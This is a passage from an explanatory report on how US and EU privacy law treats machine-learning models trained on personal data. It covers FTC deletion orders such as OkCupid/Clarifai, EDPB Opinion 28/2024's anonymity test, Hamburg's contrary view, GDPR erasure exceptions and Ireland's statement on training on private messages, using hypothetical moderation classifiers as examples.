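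### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

A later FTC case about photos and face recognition ended differently. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of the AI company Clarifai emailed a founder of the dating service OkCupid in September 2014 asking for large sets of users' photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location data, without a formal agreement or any limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and OkCupid later denied its involvement to users and the press.

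On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed a settlement with OkCupid's operator, Humor Rainbow, and its affiliate Match Group Americas. Soon afterward, Clarifai announced that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Because of the timing, a reader could easily conclude that the FTC had ordered the deletion.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a defendant. The order prohibits the two defendant companies, and people acting with them who know of the order, from misrepresenting how OkCupid handles personal data. It would last for 20 years. The FTC notes that such an order has the force of law only once a judge has approved and signed it.

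Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), which cites a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC's complaint and order don't mention either deletion. Clarifai has not disclosed how long it used the models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

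A likely reason the order has no deletion clause is that the models belonged to Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing. The FTC's inability to fine this kind of first offence does not explain the omission, since Everalbum's case relied on the same section of the FTC Act and did lead to a deletion order. If a moderation team passes reports to an outside labelling firm or a research group, an order against the team might likewise not reach models built by the recipient.

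### A retreat from deletion orders

The settlement was the FTC's first privacy case under this section of the Act since Andrew Ferguson became its chair. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the settlement differs from many earlier orders in requiring no ongoing compliance programme and no notice to users. The companies still have to report to the FTC after one year and keep certain records.

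On the day the FTC announced the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The journalists Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, conclude from this that such orders may become rare. Under the previous chair, Lina Khan, they were common in settlements with companies including Amazon and Weight Watchers. The FTC also required no deletion in a recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

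Meador added that all options remained "on the table", so the FTC has not given up the remedy. It also still requires companies to delete some data. In a September 2025 settlement, Apitor agreed to delete children's information on request, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. But that duty is much narrower than destroying every model trained on the data. A US moderation team that misleads its users now seems less likely to lose its classifier than in 2021.

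### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In the EU, a user can have a right to erasure even if nobody lied to them. If a classifier contains the user's personal data, that right could extend to the classifier as well as to their stored messages. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the board answered that December.

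The answer was no. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that a model's parameters can retain information from the training data even though they contain no readable records. A model is anonymous only if two things are both so unlikely as to be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
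2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Extraction includes probabilistic inference, so an attacker does not have to recover an exact sentence. An authority must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on factors such as cost, time, available technology and what else an attacker might know. The authority should also consider leaks and unintended uses of the model.

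The EDPB distinguishes between a public model and one that only employees can use. An unknown number of people may attack a public model with unknown methods, so a company may have to test it against stronger attacks. Resisting well-known attacks does not show that a model would resist others, and this is also the main weakness of tests of unlearning.

The board expects companies to document their tests and their reasons for choosing particular training methods. If the documentation does not show that a company took effective steps to make its model anonymous, the authority can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

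The EDPB suggests recording the ratio of training data to parameters, because it may affect how much a model can memorise. If Dana's service trains a classifier the size of BERT on 125,000 messages, the classifier has 880 parameters per message. The grooming detector had about 25 conversation segments for each trained parameter. It could memorise much less, but the ratio doesn't prove that it was anonymous.

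### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a very different position. Its July 2024 discussion paper argued that a large language model does not store personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR.

The argument is that a language model breaks its training text into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. On this view, "Maya" and "meds" may both be tokens, but neither contains a fact about a particular Maya, and the model keeps no record that joins them. The model composes any sentence about her anew, and a match with the training text could be a coincidence. The argument also holds that deliberately extracting training data may take so much effort that the law should not treat it as a likely means of identification.

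It follows that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and that training a model unlawfully does not make it unlawful to use. The company that trained it would still be answerable for the training.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) holds that information can relate to a person even when software has encoded it in a form nobody can read directly, and it applies this to model parameters. When a model reproduces long passages of its training text, as earlier Gemma models sometimes did, coincidence is a poor explanation.

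Hamburg's argument about effort is harder to dismiss, because cost and time count under EU law. But the effort can fall quickly, as it did for identifying forum users, so a company that relied on this argument would have to keep checking that it still holds.

The EDPB's opinion is general guidance that national authorities should take into account as far as possible. It does not decide whether any particular model is anonymous. Hamburg's regulator can still find that individual models are anonymous, but the opinion rules out assuming the same answer for every model.

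### A classifier that outputs only a score

Hamburg's view is easier to defend for a moderation classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier can't write out Maya's name or repeat Ben's message. It takes a text that somebody already has and returns a number, such as 0.97. If Hamburg is right that language models store no personal data, the classifier stores none either. The service could then answer Dana's request by deleting her 17 messages and any scores or labels it had stored about her, and leave the classifier unchanged.

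The number may still reveal information under the EDPB's test. The board lists membership inference as one way to obtain information from a model, and in Ben's case such an attack could reveal that Ana reported him.

The likely result depends on who can use the classifier:

- **Internal classifier.** Outsiders see only that a message has disappeared, and staff have limited access to the scores. The service has a reasonable chance of showing that the risk is insignificant.
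- **Public classifier.** Anyone can download the parameters and calculate exact scores, as with WhatsApp's Scam Alert. The company would need much stronger evidence, especially for unusual messages.

In both cases, the test has to hold for every person in the training data, so an average result is not enough. Hughes and colleagues' attack, for example, worked much better on ambiguous conversations than on clear ones.

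Differential privacy could supply some of that evidence, and the EDPB calls such techniques crucial to its assessment of training methods. It sets no maximum ε. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that Ana reported him, and the guarantee covers her whole report with a negligible δ. After any result from the classifier, his belief can rise to at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 52% at ε = 0.1, which an authority might well call insignificant. It rises to 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5. These are worst-case limits, but a service that relied on the guarantee alone would need an ε well below the values common in production.

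Even if the classifier is anonymous, the GDPR usually covers its use. When the classifier scores Dana's next message, the message and the score are both personal data.

### After unlawful training

Suppose an authority finds that the service had no valid legal basis for training on private reports. What happens to the classifier? The EDPB considers three scenarios:

| Scenario | Example | Effect on later use |
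|---|---|---|
| The same company uses a model that still contains personal data | The service runs its own classifier | Authorities decide case by case. The unlawful training counts against the company if it relies on its legitimate interests |
| Another company uses such a model | A small forum adopts the classifier | The forum should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach |
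| A company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The classifier passes the two-part test | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect it |

In the second scenario, the amount of checking depends on the risk. A forum with three volunteer moderators could find out whether a regulator had already ruled against a large company, though it could not reconstruct how that company trained its model.

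The third scenario gives companies a strong reason to make their models anonymous, because they might then be able to keep a classifier that was trained illegally. Merely asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough, and European authorities can still take action over the original training. The FTC was much harsher with Everalbum, which had to delete its models whether or not they contained any recoverable information.

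Regulators can fine a company, temporarily restrict its data processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, they may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. They can do this without waiting for a complaint.

Any such order must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could correct the problem by retraining the model.

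This makes the effort of retraining legally relevant. A developer whose language model took months to train can argue that retraining it from scratch because of one person's data would be disproportionate. Dana's service, which can retrain its classifier in 70 to 80 minutes, would find that argument harder to make. SISA and similar methods might also weaken a large developer's defence, because they make it feasible to retrain only part of a system.

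### When a service can refuse erasure

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lists situations in which the right to erasure does not apply, to the extent that the organisation needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or an official task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair the work or make it impossible
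- legal claims

Suppose Ben publicly posts a credible threat to kill Maya, then asks the social network to erase it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The network can refuse Ben's request while it needs the post for that report. If it removed the post or suspended Ben's account, he also has at least six months to complain, and the network may need the post to judge his complaint.

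Neither reason automatically allows the network to train on the post, because each applies only "to the extent" that processing is necessary. The police need the text, the time and the account, but they don't need a classifier that has learned from the post. The network could keep the post in a restricted evidence store and delete it from the training set. The order against Everalbum similarly allowed the company to preserve evidence only while a legal duty lasted.

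A duty to report harm is different from a duty to detect it. The EU's temporary rules on child sexual abuse permit but don't require some services to scan private messages, so a service that scans voluntarily can't cite them as a legal obligation to keep its training data. A future law requiring detection would strengthen that argument, but the service would still have to explain why it needed a particular person's messages.

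US law requires a service that reports child sexual abuse material to preserve the contents of the report for a year. But the exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a company would need a different justification for keeping a European user's messages. It might be able to rely on the exception for legal claims, or on a European duty that covered the same evidence.

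The research exception would probably not cover Dana's 12 replies, because losing them from a set of 125,000 would hardly impair a moderation team's work. The case for using the exception is stronger for rare abuse, where deletions can leave too few examples to study. The company would still have to show that it was doing genuine research rather than routine product development.

### Ireland's statement on private communications

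Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. On 4 December 2026 it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages, but they promised not to after talks with the regulator.

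The commission called training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that such training does not comply with the GDPR. It made no exception for any purpose, so its statement, read literally, would cover a classifier trained on the chat that Ana reported.

However, the statement concerns agents that people connect to an entire inbox, and it does not mention moderation or safety models. Ana, by contrast, chose to report part of one conversation because she believed it contained a threat. Meta may review up to 30 messages after a Messenger report, while an email account can hold years of correspondence. The EDPB's draft guidelines on moderation also treat legitimate interests as a suitable legal basis for voluntary efforts to find illegal content, which would make little sense if all training of this kind were forbidden.

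The commission's concern about people who don't know that an agent is processing their messages applies equally to Maya. The commission reminds people of their right to opt out of training, but she may have no account and no setting to change.

The different kinds of safety training therefore carry different risks:

| Training data | How the statement might apply |
|---|---|
| Messages that a user reported as harmful | Uncertain, but the report and the safety purpose help the company |
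| Chats that a user marked as safe and shared | Weaker case, because nobody accuses the other person of anything |
| Ordinary private chats, processed on users' phones | Hard to reconcile with the literal wording, even if the chats never leave the phone |
| Artificial messages written from a policy | Outside the statement if the generator learned nothing from private messages |

The case of Grace, the letting agent whose messages Leo shared after a false scam warning, belongs in the second row. The grooming detector's proposed design belongs in the third row. Federated learning keeps Nora's messages on her phone, but the phone still trains the model on them.

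Maya's health adds a further obstacle, because the commission warned companies not to train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Opinion 28/2024 also cites a Court of Justice ruling that if a company can't separate the sensitive items in a set of data when it collects them, a single one brings the whole set under the stricter rules. One remark about medication could therefore bring all 30 messages in a reported conversation under those rules.

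The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The report describes a voluntary process in which the Commission tries to influence products before their release. This process is separate from formal inquiries, and the companies' promises are not a formal ruling. The Commission's use of the process for AI products grew significantly over the period. The process can prevent harm sooner than an investigation, but it produces fewer public decisions that a moderation team could use to predict what the regulator will allow. The report has sections on the right to object, data minimisation and children, but none on erasure.

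### Is an edited model enough?

Neither Opinion 28/2024 nor the Irish statement accepts unlearning, output filters or differential privacy as satisfying an erasure request. The Everalbum order did not allow them as substitutes for destroying a model. In October 2026 the UK's ICO obtained commitments from ten AI developers, but such commitments don't determine whether a company has complied with a particular person's request.

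The EDPB mentions all three techniques. It discusses unlearning and output filters as measures that can reduce the effect on people when a company relies on legitimate interests. For example, a company could let people report that a model has memorised their data, and the company could then try to remove that data. These measures may help justify the processing, but the board does not equate them with erasure.

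If differential privacy is strong enough to make a classifier anonymous, the classifier contains no personal data for Dana to have erased, though the service would still have to delete her stored messages. A weaker guarantee does not remove anything she contributed.

France's regulator, the CNIL, has gone further on output filters. Its 2025 guidance on people's rights favours retraining where this is proportionate, but accepts sufficiently robust filters where it isn't. This is general guidance, not a decision on an actual request, and it fits chatbots better than classifiers because a chatbot can refuse to discuss a particular person. A classifier's output never mentions that person, so the closest equivalent would be to hide its scores or make them less precise, which would not affect a copy that someone had already downloaded.

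Another problem with approximate unlearning is that a company can rarely prove it worked. For a simple classifier, though, an authority might accept a method with a mathematical guarantee.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, subject to safeguards, and would narrow the definition of personal data.

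The member states rejected the narrower definition in October 2026, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. For now, a moderation team has to follow the existing GDPR.

The Commission's proposal also covers sensitive data that remains in a model. A company that had tried to keep such data out of its training set but later found some would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could instead prevent the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others.

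That would explicitly allow output controls as a substitute for removal under EU law, but only for special category data that the company had tried to avoid. It could help the developer of a very large language model that had memorized Maya's medical history from a web page. It would probably not help Dana's service, which could remove Maya's message and retrain its classifier in just over an hour.
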